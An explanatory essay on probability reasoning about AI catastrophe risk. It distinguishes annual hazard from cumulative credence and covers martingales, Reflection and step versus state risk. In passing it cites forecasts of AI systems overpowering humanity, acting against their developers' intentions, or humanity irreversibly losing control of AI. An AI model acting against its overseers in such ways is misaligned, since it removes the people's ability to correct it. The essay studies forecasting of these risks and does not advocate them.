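# Rising AI risk and conservation of expected evidence

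## Two quantities that are both called risk

Conservation of expected evidence is the rule of probability theory that a person's present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold in the future, each weighted by how likely they think they are to hold it. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them more confident of a claim ought to be more confident of it today. The rule often comes up in arguments about whether advanced AI could kill everyone or do damage on a similar scale, because many people who worry about this also expect the danger to grow.

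Suppose someone says that AI risk will be higher in 2035 than in 2027, because AI systems will be more capable and people will have handed more work over to them. Someone else replies that a good Bayesian (a person who treats beliefs as probabilities and uses the laws of probability to revise them when evidence comes in) should already have raised their probability if they expect the risk to go up.

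This is close to textbook advice. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki page by Vladimir_Nesov, Ruby and colleagues on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, tells readers who can foresee a change of belief in one direction to "just go ahead and update now". But that advice is about how the probability of a single hypothesis, H, changes as observations come in. The first speaker was comparing two different claims, "a catastrophe happens in 2027" and "a catastrophe happens in 2035", and probability theory doesn't require different claims to be equally likely. The second speaker mistook a remark about the yearly chance of catastrophe for a prediction about how confident the first speaker will one day be that a catastrophe happens by some date.

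A person can expect the yearly chance of catastrophe to rise for decades without having any reason to raise their probability of "a catastrophe by 2100" today, because that probability already accounts for the higher risk in later years. Conservation of expected evidence applies to that probability and does not require the yearly chance to stay level.

The reply would be right if the first speaker had said, "I give 10% to a catastrophe by 2100, and averaging over everything I might learn, I expect to give it 30% by 2035." Both numbers would then be for the same claim with the same end date, and the speaker would be admitting that 10% is too low by their own lights. The averaging matters because a rise can be more likely than a fall, provided that the fall would be large enough to balance it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on AI risk written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, calls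 it a misconception that a Bayesian can never predict the direction in which their probability will move.

### The terms, with everyday cases

A *credence* is a person's probability for a proposition, given the evidence they have at the time. Two people can both reason well and have different credences if their evidence differs. Someone who looks at a grey sky may have a credence of 70% that it will rain this afternoon, while a colleague who has just checked the radar has 20%.

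A *fixed proposition* is a claim whose content does not depend on when someone says it. "It rains in Leeds on 4 May 2027" is fixed. "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" is not, because it refers to Tuesday when said on Monday and to Wednesday when said on Tuesday. A forecaster can give it 20% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday without changing their mind about the weather on either day.

The *annual hazard* is the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. For example, the annual hazard of death rises with age in adulthood. In a rich country, a thirty-year-old's chance of dying within the year is well under 1%, and a ninety-year-old's is above 10%. Thirty-year-olds know roughly how their hazard will rise. This affects when they expect to die, but it doesn't make them more confident that they will die someday, because they are already about as confident of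 that as anyone can be.

The ninety-year-old's 10% applies only to people who have reached ninety. A thirty-year-old's probability of dying at ninety is much lower, because they may die before then. Similarly, "AI risk in 2035", as an annual hazard, means the chance of a catastrophe in 2035 if none has occurred by the end of 2034. An annual hazard that someone estimates now for a later year is a *forecast hazard*, and the first speaker was comparing two of these.

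*Cumulative risk* is the probability that the event happens at some point before a stated date. For a couple who take out a mortgage at the start of 2027, an example is the probability that one of them dies before the last payment is due at the end of 2051. This probability combines the hazards from all twenty-five years. A later end date cannot lower it, even if the hazards are falling, because the longer period includes the shorter one. People can also misread a forecaster who gives a higher figure for 2100 than for 2050 as having become more worried, when the two figures just cover periods of different lengths.

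The mortgage runs over a *fixed window*, a period with set calendar dates. A *moving window* is a period counted from the time of the estimate. Doctors use one when they calculate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. At fifty the calculation covers the patient's fifties, and at sixty it covers their sixties. The second figure is usually higher, even if nothing unexpected has happened to the patient's health. This doesn't mean the doctor should have given the higher figure ten years earlier, because the two figures cover different decades.

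Carlsmith also uses death as an example, for a somewhat different purpose. A patient who has always known that they will die someday sees their scans and hears an estimate in months. Their credence in dying someday hardly changes, but their credence in dying before the end of next year rises sharply, as it should, because the scans are new evidence. Carlsmith thinks that the patient often also takes in for the first time what it means to be mortal, though they had the information all along. They could have made that part of the change earlier, and he worries that people will treat AI the same way.

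### The three-decade example

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster assigns a 1% probability to an AI catastrophe in 2027–2036, 3% to one in 2037–2046, 6% to one in 2047–2056, and 90% to none by the end of 2056. These numbers are invented for illustration.

She agrees with the first speaker that the risk is rising, and thinks a catastrophe is six times as likely in the third decade as in the first. Her credence that there will be no catastrophe between 2027 and 2056 is 90%, so her credence that there will be one is 10%. That 10% already includes the increase, because 6% of it is for 2047–2056, the most dangerous decade. If she followed advice to raise the total because the risk is rising, she would be counting that decade twice.

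She could also have put the three figures in the opposite order, with 6% in the first decade and 1% in the last, and the total would still have been 10%. Someone could reasonably object that her 6% should be 20%, but they would need to support that with an argument about AI, not just point out that her figures rise.

### How people talk about AI risk

Public statements often contain both quantities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave in line with human goals, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that he also considered the risk from existing models low. These estimates are consistent and need not match, because they measure different things. The higher one is a cumulative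 risk over ten years, in which he worries that AI systems may come to improve themselves. The lower one is close to a present hazard, but not exactly one, because a company can release a new model in the middle of a year. "The next decade" ended in 2036 when he wrote it, so if he repeats the sentence in 2029, he will be making a different claim, about the decade ending in 2039.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). This is roughly the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions where much depends on them. The new label does not show whether the company had become more pessimistic, because each estimate concerned the risk at the time, and the risk could have risen exactly as staff had long expected. However, Anthropic cited recent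 cybersecurity incidents, which are evidence and may well have raised somebody's credence in a catastrophe by 2056 too. To find out, one would have to ask for that credence separately.

The figure people most often ask for is "p(doom)" (p for probability). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses it to mean experts' best guess at the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe or apocalypse. General usage is rarely more exact than that, and people often give the number without a date or a definition of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Academic vocabulary would not fully solve this, since the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), surveys several rival definitions of "existential catastrophe"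 and finds its meaning not completely clear.

The dates vary just as much. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King lists some of the things p(doom) can mean. It can be the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It can also be the probability that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board), given that someone does, or the same conditional probability for superintelligence, which would far surpass us. One person could give very different answers to these four questions without contradicting themselves.

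When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom) in September 2025, he gave a typical answer, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He may have had a date and a definition in mind, but the figure came with neither. A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set it beside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, as if both men had answered the same question. If Amodei says 35% next year, nobody will be able to tell from the two numbers whether he has changed his mind, is considering a different period, or is counting more outcomes as bad. An undated p(doom) refers to a fixed proposition if it means "ever", but not if it means "in the next ten years or so", because that period moves forward with each new estimate.

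The missing date also makes it easy to confuse hazard with credence within a single sentence. Axios, in its piece on how AI could kill us all, reports that, in the view of many people who lead or research AI, p(doom) becomes "increasingly more likely" once artificial general intelligence arrives. This could mean that the years after AGI arrives will be more dangerous than the years before, which is an ordinary claim about hazard. It could also mean that credence in a catastrophe by 2100 will rise when AGI arrives, which is an odder claim. Anyone certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 should already have included its arrival in their estimate. Anyone unsure may reasonably become more worried when it arrives, but then they should become less worried if it doesn't.

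### The opposite error

Once people learn that a hazard can rise without any error in their forecasts, they can use this to excuse real errors. Suppose someone gives a low probability of catastrophe by a certain year, watches AI improve about as fast as they predicted, and then gives a much higher probability for the same year. Asked why, they say the number went up because AI is more dangerous now than it was. That may be true, but they had expected AI to become more dangerous, and their first estimate already covered the years in which it did.

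Carlsmith describes this pattern in people who grew much more worried after trying GPT-4. He thinks the change can make sense if they had not expected AI to get so good so soon. Those who had expected it learned little from the model's arrival, so they should already have had most of the worry.

He includes himself in this criticism. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. The 5% already covered every year up to 2070, so a rise in the danger that he expected during those years cannot explain the change. He allows that he may have seen evidence worrying enough to justify the new figure, but he also thinks that the old one may simply have been too low, in which case it is "best to just say oops".

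He would have had more of an excuse if his 5% had been for "the next fifty years". Fifty years counted from a later date leaves out the years that have passed and includes the same number of later ones. If those later years are much more dangerous, the estimate should rise even without new evidence.

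## What conservation of expected evidence requires

The forecaster in the three-decade example has a credence of 10% in H, the proposition that a catastrophe will occur between 2027 and 2056. Suppose she is waiting for the results of a large safety test of advanced AI systems. She gives a bad result, E, a probability of 20% and thinks it would raise her credence in H to 30%. A good result would lower it to 5%. These numbers, like her others, are illustrative.

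If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Writing P(H|E) for the probability of H given E, we get what textbooks call the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not E)P(H|not E)

Her numbers fit: 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%.

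Every term in this equation is a credence that she has today. P(H|E) is how likely she now thinks a catastrophe is if the test goes badly. The equation constrains her later credences only if she will adopt that credence after a bad result. Philosophers call this way of updating *conditionalization*. A person who conditionalizes replaces P(H) with P(H|E) when she learns E and nothing more. If she does this, her credence now (the left-hand side) equals the average of the credences she might have after the test (the right-hand side).

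Suppose she had said instead that a good result would leave her at 10%. The average would then be 6% + 8% = 14%, so her current 10% would be too low. Vladimir_Nesov and colleagues describe the requirement as a balance in which the rise times its probability must equal the fall times its probability. In her original estimates, a 20% chance of a 20-point rise balances an 80% chance of a 5-point fall. So if a bad result would worry her, a good one has to reassure her at least a little. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only a priori arguments for comfort, and nobody who updates that way can keep the average equal to their current estimate.

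### Average and direction

Carlsmith uses an example to correct the misconception that a Bayesian can never predict which way their credence will move. Someone is 99% sure that Trump won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99% sure that their credence will rise to 100%. They can't raise it to 100% in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to 0%, and the two possibilities average out at 99%.

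The mistake also turns up in technical work. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether language models revise their beliefs as a Bayesian would. Its formula correctly tests the average change, which should be zero whatever the starting belief, but the explanation that follows adds the claim that the starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI agents. But a starting belief of 99% predicts the direction very well when the answer is about to come out.

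Carlsmith's other case is closer to the argument about AI risk. He wrote it in 2023, when GPT-6 was a name for some future system (OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6). Someone gives 80% to GPT-6 being "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of doom, Carlsmith's shorthand for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their credence in doom today should therefore be

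80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 40% + 2% = 42%.

Someone who puts AI risk at 42% can be 80% confident that they will become more worried when GPT-6 appears. But their estimate would rise by only 8 points, to 50%, whereas it could fall by 32 points, to 10%.

Carlsmith is bothered by a different error. Long before GPT-6 arrives, the same person might guess that they would be at 20% if it turned out scary smart and at 10% otherwise, which gives 18% overall. Then GPT-6 arrives, about as impressive as they predicted, and they find themselves at 50% rather than the 20% that their overall estimate relied on.

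### Many observations

Evidence about AI arrives over years, so the rule has to work for more than one test. Write C₀ for the forecaster's credence in H today, C₁ for her credence after the next observation, and so on. At each step t, the average of the values that the next credence might take, given everything she knows at that point, is the credence she has:

E[Cₜ₊₁ | everything known at t] = Cₜ

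Here E[ ] means the probability-weighted average. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. A standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the average outcome of the next round is always the present amount. The property also holds over longer periods. C₂ averages to C₁, and C₁ averages to C₀, so C₂ averages to C₀. The forecaster's average credence is therefore 10% both at the end of 2027 and at the end of 2040.

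At the end of 2056 the question will be settled, and her credence will be 100% or 0%. She now gives a 10% chance to its being 100%, so the average is still 10%. This average has to include the futures in which the catastrophe has happened, even those in which nobody survives to hold a credence. If she averages only over futures in which someone can still ask her, she will get less than 10%.

The fact that a credence has been rising is no reason to raise it further before new evidence arrives. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case equivalent to tossing a coin. An analyst starts out evenly split between two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has some unknown chance of heads, with every value equally likely. After five heads in a row, the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis is about 84%. The sixth toss has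 about an 80% chance of being another head, which would raise the credence to about 90%. A tail would cut it to about 60%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two possible credences average 84%, the same as the current one. The credence will probably rise again, but the analyst should not change it until the coin lands, because thinking about future tosses adds no information.

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) applies the same idea to medicine. It follows a patient's risk of one fixed outcome, such as dying in hospital, as vital signs and then laboratory results come in. If the doctor updates coherently, that risk is a martingale. The paper calls this property an idealization, because real estimates come from imperfect statistical models. It proposes grouping patients by their current estimate and checking whether the next change averages roughly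 zero in each group. The ten-year heart risk from the previous section would not have to pass this check, because its window moves.

### Trusting one's later opinion

The derivation so far is about evidence. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle about a person's own later opinions, which he called *Reflection*. Suppose someone learns that next year their credence in H will be r. According to Reflection, their credence in H on that supposition should be r today:

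P(H | my later credence in H is r) = r

Anyone who follows this principle treats their future self as an expert, and their present credence equals the credence they expect, on average, to have later. The principle applies regardless of how the future self forms its opinion, but philosophers soon found cases where that matters.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several cases in which people should not adopt the credence they expect to have later. In David Christensen's case, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take it tomorrow should not be that confident today. William Talbott's case involves only ordinary forgetting. Suppose you are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will later remember only that you have it about one night in ten. Your credence that you had it tonight will then be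 10%, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, repairs the principle for cases where you lose information. Roughly, you should believe what you expect your later self would believe if she were given the evidence you have now but she has lost. Briggs offers a more general repair, *Qualified Reflection*, which applies to people who are certain that they will conditionalize and that whatever they take as evidence will be true. Briggs derives it from the axioms of probability under some further idealizations, such as perfect knowledge of one's own credences.

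Hardly anyone is certain of both, so Briggs adds a correction for the error one expects. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that you will fully believe whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed right and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. Your credence in heads today, given that you will end up certain of heads, should therefore be 95%. This is the later credence of 100% minus the 5 points by which you expect it to be too high.

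The average must also use the person's own probabilities. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model people who doubt that a source of information works as described. Imagine an AI company that says its audit flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. A reader gives a 10% probability to a certain system being dangerous, but she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the audit just flags half of all systems at random. To her, the chance of a flag is therefore 70% for a dangerous system and 30% for a safe one. A flag would raise her probability of danger to about 21% and a pass would lower it to about 5%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average to 10%. Someone who trusts the company expects fewer flags than she does, and so calculates that the reader's probability will fall to about 7% on average. That predicted fall comes from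 their disagreement about the audit, and the reader has not violated conservation of expected evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained the averaging rule for a general audience in his August 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The essay is again about making observations, so cases like the drug don't count against it. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a later discussion thread, a true Bayesian can seek evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it, because on average they expect to end up exactly as confident as they started.

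### The argument from betting

One well-known argument that credences should obey such rules is that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a *Dutch book*.

Carlsmith sketches a bet that exploits someone who says 20% for doom if GPT-6 is scary smart, but who would really jump to 50% on seeing it. A bookmaker who knows about the jump can turn this bet into a certain loss for her (ignoring the problem that nobody could collect on doom). Today he pays her $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes, and they agree to cancel the sale if GPT-6 is not scary smart. She considers $20 a fair price. He adds a side bet in which she wins $6 if GPT-6 is scary smart and loses $24 if it isn't, which is also fair given her 80% probability that it will be.

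If GPT-6 disappoints, they cancel the ticket and she is down $24. If GPT-6 is scary smart, her probability of doom is now 50%, so she is willing to buy the ticket back for $50. She has then lost $30 on the ticket and won $6 on the side bet, so she is again down $24. In both cases she no longer owes anyone the $100, so she loses $24 whether or not doom comes.

This Dutch book works against someone who fails to conditionalize, and the argument goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Van Fraassen defended Reflection with almost the same bets, except that his ticket and side bet depend on what the person later believes. If we replace "GPT-6 is scary smart" with "she later has a credence of 50% in doom" and keep the other numbers, she loses $24 again.

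This argument would also count against someone who knows about the flying drug and sensibly refuses to believe in advance that they can fly. Briggs wants to keep the betting argument for conditionalization rather than reject all betting arguments across time. To distinguish the two sets of bets, Briggs asks how each would turn out if the person's beliefs were different. Someone who fails to conditionalize would still lose, provided that the evidence they learn is true. Someone who violates Reflection would lose only in situations where their beliefs lead them to take all the bets. Briggs concludes that the first set of bets reveals incoherence and the second only *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one will be incoherent later. That suspicion can be reasonable, for instance in someone who is about to take LSQ.

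Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that the second book guarantees a loss. The bookmaker has to know when the person's credence has reached 50%, because only then should he sell the ticket back, and people misread each other's credences and their own. If he misses the moment and doom never comes, the person keeps her $20 and wins $6 on the side bet. Rescorla proves that, once we allow for such mistakes, no one who conditionalizes and obeys the axioms of probability faces a guaranteed loss, whether or not they obey Reflection. He also agrees with Mahtani that Briggs's test gives the wrong result for a variant of Reflection that applies to people who will know their own later credences. That variant faces the same sort of counterexample, yet the test would class those who violate it as irrational.

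Van Fraassen himself had moved away from betting arguments by then. Critics kept raising cases like that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens would rob him of his judgement, and van Fraassen (1995) gave a new argument for Reflection that did not use Dutch books.

These objections matter for AI risk because they give a person who expects to become frightened a legitimate reason not to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane and so should not raise their estimate at home. Similarly, a person who puts AI risk at 10% and expects a startling demonstration to push them to 50% can stay at 10% if they think the increase would come from panic. But they then have to say that their future self will be wrong despite having more evidence and a closer view. For that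 reason, Carlsmith usually trusts the future self, and he thinks the same trust should apply if the future self looks at advanced AI and feels calmer.

### How much more worried one can expect to become

For someone who does trust their later self, the averaging rule limits how likely a large rise in credence can be. Suppose their credence in a fixed proposition is p, and q is the probability that it will be at least x times as high on a given later date. The futures with such a rise contribute at least q × xp to the average, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero because no credence is negative. The average is p, so q × xp is at most p, and q is at most 1/x.

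The limit also holds for the chance of *ever* reaching that level. If the person records their credence the first time it reaches xp, or their final credence if it never does, the recorded figure still averages p, for the same reason that no rule for when to stop playing can give a gambler an edge in a fair game. The same arithmetic then applies to the recorded figure. This result is called Ville's inequality.

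Carlsmith applies the limit to someone who puts the probability of AI doom at 1%. They should give at most a 50% chance to ever being at 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever being at 10%. The limit for ever reaching 50% is 2%. Most people in this position should give lower figures, because the limit is exact only if their credence drops to zero when it doesn't rise to the higher figure. If their credence will either rise to 10% or fall to 0.5%, the chance that it rises can only be about 5%.

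Someone with a very low credence in doom should also be very confident that they will never hold a much higher one. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that estimate should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever being at 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.) Carlsmith also imagines someone who will stay below one in a thousand until the argument for doom appears in a journal like *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would take them above 1%, that possibility alone should already put them above one in a thousand.

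The limit also applies to downward changes in the credence of people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone with 99% credence in doom should give at most a 10% chance to it ever falling to 90%, because their credence in survival would have to rise tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not determine when an event will happen. It applies to both "a catastrophe in 2047–2056" and "a catastrophe by 2056". The forecaster's later credences must average 6% for the first and 10% for the second. The same rule would apply if her figures ran in the opposite order.

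Conservation of expected evidence also does not fix the size of any single change. Her 10% could creep down over thirty years or jump to 90% in an afternoon. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, any set of possible later credences that averages to the present one can arise from some body of evidence. The expected total movement is limited, though. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), the martingale property implies that the expected movement of a belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If we measure movement as the sum of the squared changes, someone at 10% should expect a total of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 by the time the question is settled. One swing from 10% to 30% and back accounts for 0.08 of that. A forecaster who expects to make that swing every year is expecting too much movement, although a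 single history can exceed the average.

Conservation of expected evidence does not restrict how a hazard changes over time. A forecaster can put the annual hazard at about 0.1% for 2027 and about 0.6% for 2050, because the two figures are probabilities of different events.

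## How annual risk can rise while cumulative credence stays put

Let T be the year in which the catastrophe happens, if it ever does. In symbols, the annual hazard for a year t is:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The forecast hazard for year t equals P(T = t) divided by P(T ≥ t). A forecaster who assigns a probability to catastrophe in each future year also fixes all her forecast hazards, because her current probabilities determine both the numerator and the denominator.

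She can also go the other way, from hazards to cumulative risk. The world gets through the first year with probability 1 − h₁. If it does, it gets through the next with probability 1 − h₂, and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability of no catastrophe in n years, and the rest is the cumulative risk:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) covers the same two-way relationship for continuous time. Stating a hazard for every year gives the same information as stating a cumulative risk for every end date.

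With a hazard of 1% in every year, the formula gives these totals:

| Period | Years | Cumulative risk | Sum of the yearly hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 2027–2056 | 30 | 26% | 30% |
| 2027–2100 | 74 | 52% | 74% |

Adding up the annual hazards gives a tolerable approximation of cumulative risk over ten years but a poor one over seventy-four. The 1% hazard for 2100 applies only if the world reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, but the sum counts it in full.

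The conversion also matters for policy. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Because this rule limits a hazard, a company that stayed just under the limit for a year would still create a cumulative risk of about 11%, and three such companies would create about 30%.

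### One forecast, three hazards

If we treat each decade of the three-decade example as a single period, the forecaster's hazards are:

| Decade | Probability of a catastrophe in it | Probability of reaching it safely | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 2037–2046 | 3% | 99% | 3/99 = 3.0% |
| 2047–2056 | 6% | 96% | 6/96 = 6.25% |

Spread evenly within each decade, these hazards come to roughly 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6% a year. Putting the three decade hazards back into the formula gives 10% again.

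She holds every number in the table on the same evening at the end of 2026. The hazard rises from row to row, but she has a single credence in a catastrophe by 2056, which covers all three rows.

The same two facts hold for credit risk. *An arbitrage-free conic martingale model with application to credit risk* (2019) is about the probability that a borrower will not have defaulted by a given date. This probability is lower for later dates, since a borrower has more time to default by 2040 than by 2030. But for any one date, the probability is a martingale as information comes in, so a lender can draw a steeply falling curve today without expecting to revise any point on it downwards tomorrow.

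### Searching for socks

A hazard can rise even if someone thinks the event is equally likely to happen in each period. *Sock-dresser search*, by So8res, shows this with a puzzle. Your socks are somewhere in your room, and you think there is an 80% chance they are in your dresser, which has eight drawers. You open six drawers at random and find nothing. How likely are the socks to be in the next drawer?

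At the start, each of the eight drawers has a 10% chance of holding the socks, and the rest of the room has 20%. Finding six drawers empty removes 60 percentage points, which leaves 10 for each of the other two drawers and 20 for the rest of the room. As *Belief revision as probability elimination* explains, you then scale those 40 points up to 100%, so the next drawer has a 25% chance. The empty drawers are evidence that the socks are elsewhere in the room, and the chance that they are in the dresser has dropped from 80% to 50%. One reader objected that the original 80% should be split between the two remaining drawers, which would give the next one 40%, but that would keep the dresser's chance at 80% despite the six empty drawers.

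Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on a mathematics website, solves the same puzzle with a lost document, taken from a 1993 textbook by Ruma Falk. It assigns the 20% to two extra drawers that nobody can open, which makes ten equally likely drawers. After n drawers turn out to be empty, 10 − n remain, so the chance that the document is in the next one is 1/(10 − n). For the eight real drawers, the chances are 10%, 11%, 12.5%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 25% and 33%, each assuming that all the earlier drawers were empty.

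You could write down this whole list before opening any drawer. The same pattern appears if the drawers are replaced by the eight decades from 2027 to 2106, and a forecaster gives 10% to a catastrophe in each decade and 20% to none. Her hazard more than triples even though she considers every decade equally likely to contain the catastrophe, because each decade's 10% is a larger share of the probability that remains.

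Anyone who thinks the hazard is constant must also think the catastrophe is more likely to come in an earlier year than in a later one. If the hazard is 1% every year from 2027, the probability that the catastrophe comes in 2027 is 1%, but the probability that it comes in 2100 is 0.48%, about half that, because it will more likely than not have come already.

The sock-drawer effect is weak when the total is small, though. If the forecaster in the three-decade example had divided her 10% equally across the decades, her hazards would have been 3.3%, 3.4% and 3.6%. Her actual hazards rise from 1% to 6.25%, and nearly all of that increase comes from her beliefs about AI.

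### Why the hazard from AI might rise

The simplest reason is that the dangerous kind of system does not exist yet. Suppose that only an AI able to overpower humanity could cause the catastrophe, and that nobody has built one. The hazard for a given year is then the chance that such a system arrives that year multiplied by the chance that it causes the catastrophe if it arrives. If the chance of arrival this year is 2% and the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 10%, the hazard is 0.2%. If the system still doesn't exist some years later and the chance of arrival has grown to 10% a year, the hazard is 1%. That is five times as high, even though the forecaster still puts the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 10%.

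Her cumulative risk in this case cannot exceed 10%, however fast the chance of arrival grows, because the system arrives only once. If the chance of arrival is 2% a year for ten years and 10% a year for the next twenty, the system has about a 90% chance of arriving within the thirty years, and the cumulative risk is about 9%.

The 1% annual risk applies only while the system has not arrived. If it arrived earlier and all went well, this danger has passed, and a forecast hazard has to allow for that. From the starting date, the forecast hazard is 0.2% for the first year, about 0.8% for the eleventh and about 0.1% for the thirtieth. Putting ten years at 0.2% and twenty years at 1% into the conversion formula ignores this and gives about 20%, which is too high.

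*State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A *step risk* (also called a transition risk) comes from moving into a new state, and a *state risk* comes from staying in one. Asteroids pose a state risk, which builds up over time, so a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk begins only when the transition does, and the total risk generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The page names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

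If AI is purely a step risk, its annual hazard mostly reflects when people expect the step. A forecaster who moves her expected date for superintelligence from the 2040s to the 2030s will raise her hazard for the 2030s and lower it for later years. Her credence in a catastrophe by 2100 may hardly change, unless she thinks people would take less care if superintelligence arrived earlier.

AI may also be partly a state risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes a single launch date to simplify his calculations, but he accepts that advances and deployments may instead be gradual. He also thinks the world could become more dangerous before any launch, as systems slightly short of human-level AI help people make bioweapons, fly drone swarms or destabilise politics.

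Reliance on AI could push a state risk up further. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect companies to hand decisions to AI to save money, and expect those that would rather keep people in charge to follow so as not to lose to competitors. In some of their scenarios, humanity survives AI taking over the main decisions but dies out later from a risk that has been "quietly mounting in the background". Step risk alone would not produce that pattern. A society in this position would face a hazard every year and have fewer ways to reduce it as it gave up more control.

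*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines both kinds of risk in a model of eighteen months of very fast progress. The period begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's 75% probability that humanity irreversibly loses control of AI during this period if companies go at full speed.

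Gan measures hazard as a continuous rate per month, which can exceed 1. Adding up the rates over time gives a total H, and the probability is 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In the scenario, the rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, roughly 250 times as high. A month at that final rate would carry a risk of about 70%. Three quarters of the total H falls in the last three months.

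Gan chose this steep shape and describes the numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not as estimates, so we can't use them to predict how fast the real hazard will rise. They do show how much the hazard can rise while the cumulative risk stays the same. Someone who accepted the scenario would put the cumulative risk at 75% on the first day, when the hazard is near its lowest.

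In Gan's model, half of the full-speed hazard is state risk, which comes from operating the current system, and half is step risk, which comes from advancing to a stronger one. If companies take twice as long over the same advances, they are exposed to state risk for longer, while the total step risk stays the same. Slower progress therefore makes the world safer in this model only if people use the time for research that lowers the hazard.

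### How safety work could lower it

Gan assumes that knowledge about AI safety accumulates and reduces the hazard of every later system. In the scenario, a month of research with the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A twelve-month pause at the start would leave about 36% of the later hazard and lower the cumulative risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan set the monthly figure to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the 40% is not a finding. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

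The hazard in the full-speed scenario rises even though research continues throughout, because capability grows faster than protection. Without any safety knowledge, the final rate would have been 5.6 a month instead of 1.20.

The same competition appears in the simple case of arrival multiplied by danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives an example in which the risk of deploying a superintelligent system falls by 10% a year as safety work advances. At that rate, the 10% danger used above falls to about 3.5% after ten years. With a 10% chance of arrival, the hazard is then 0.35%, which is lower than the 1% it would have been without the safety work but still higher than the original 0.2%. If the chance of arrival stays at 10%, the hazard drops below 0.2% only after about fifteen years of safety work.

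Progress may not be that steady. Bostrom expects moderate gains while researchers can study only weaker systems, then very rapid gains for weeks or months once they can examine and test the system that worries them. After perhaps another year of fast progress, he expects gains to slow as researchers use up the easier ideas. If he is right, a company that finishes a dangerous system but waits before deploying it could cut the danger more in those few months than in years of earlier research.

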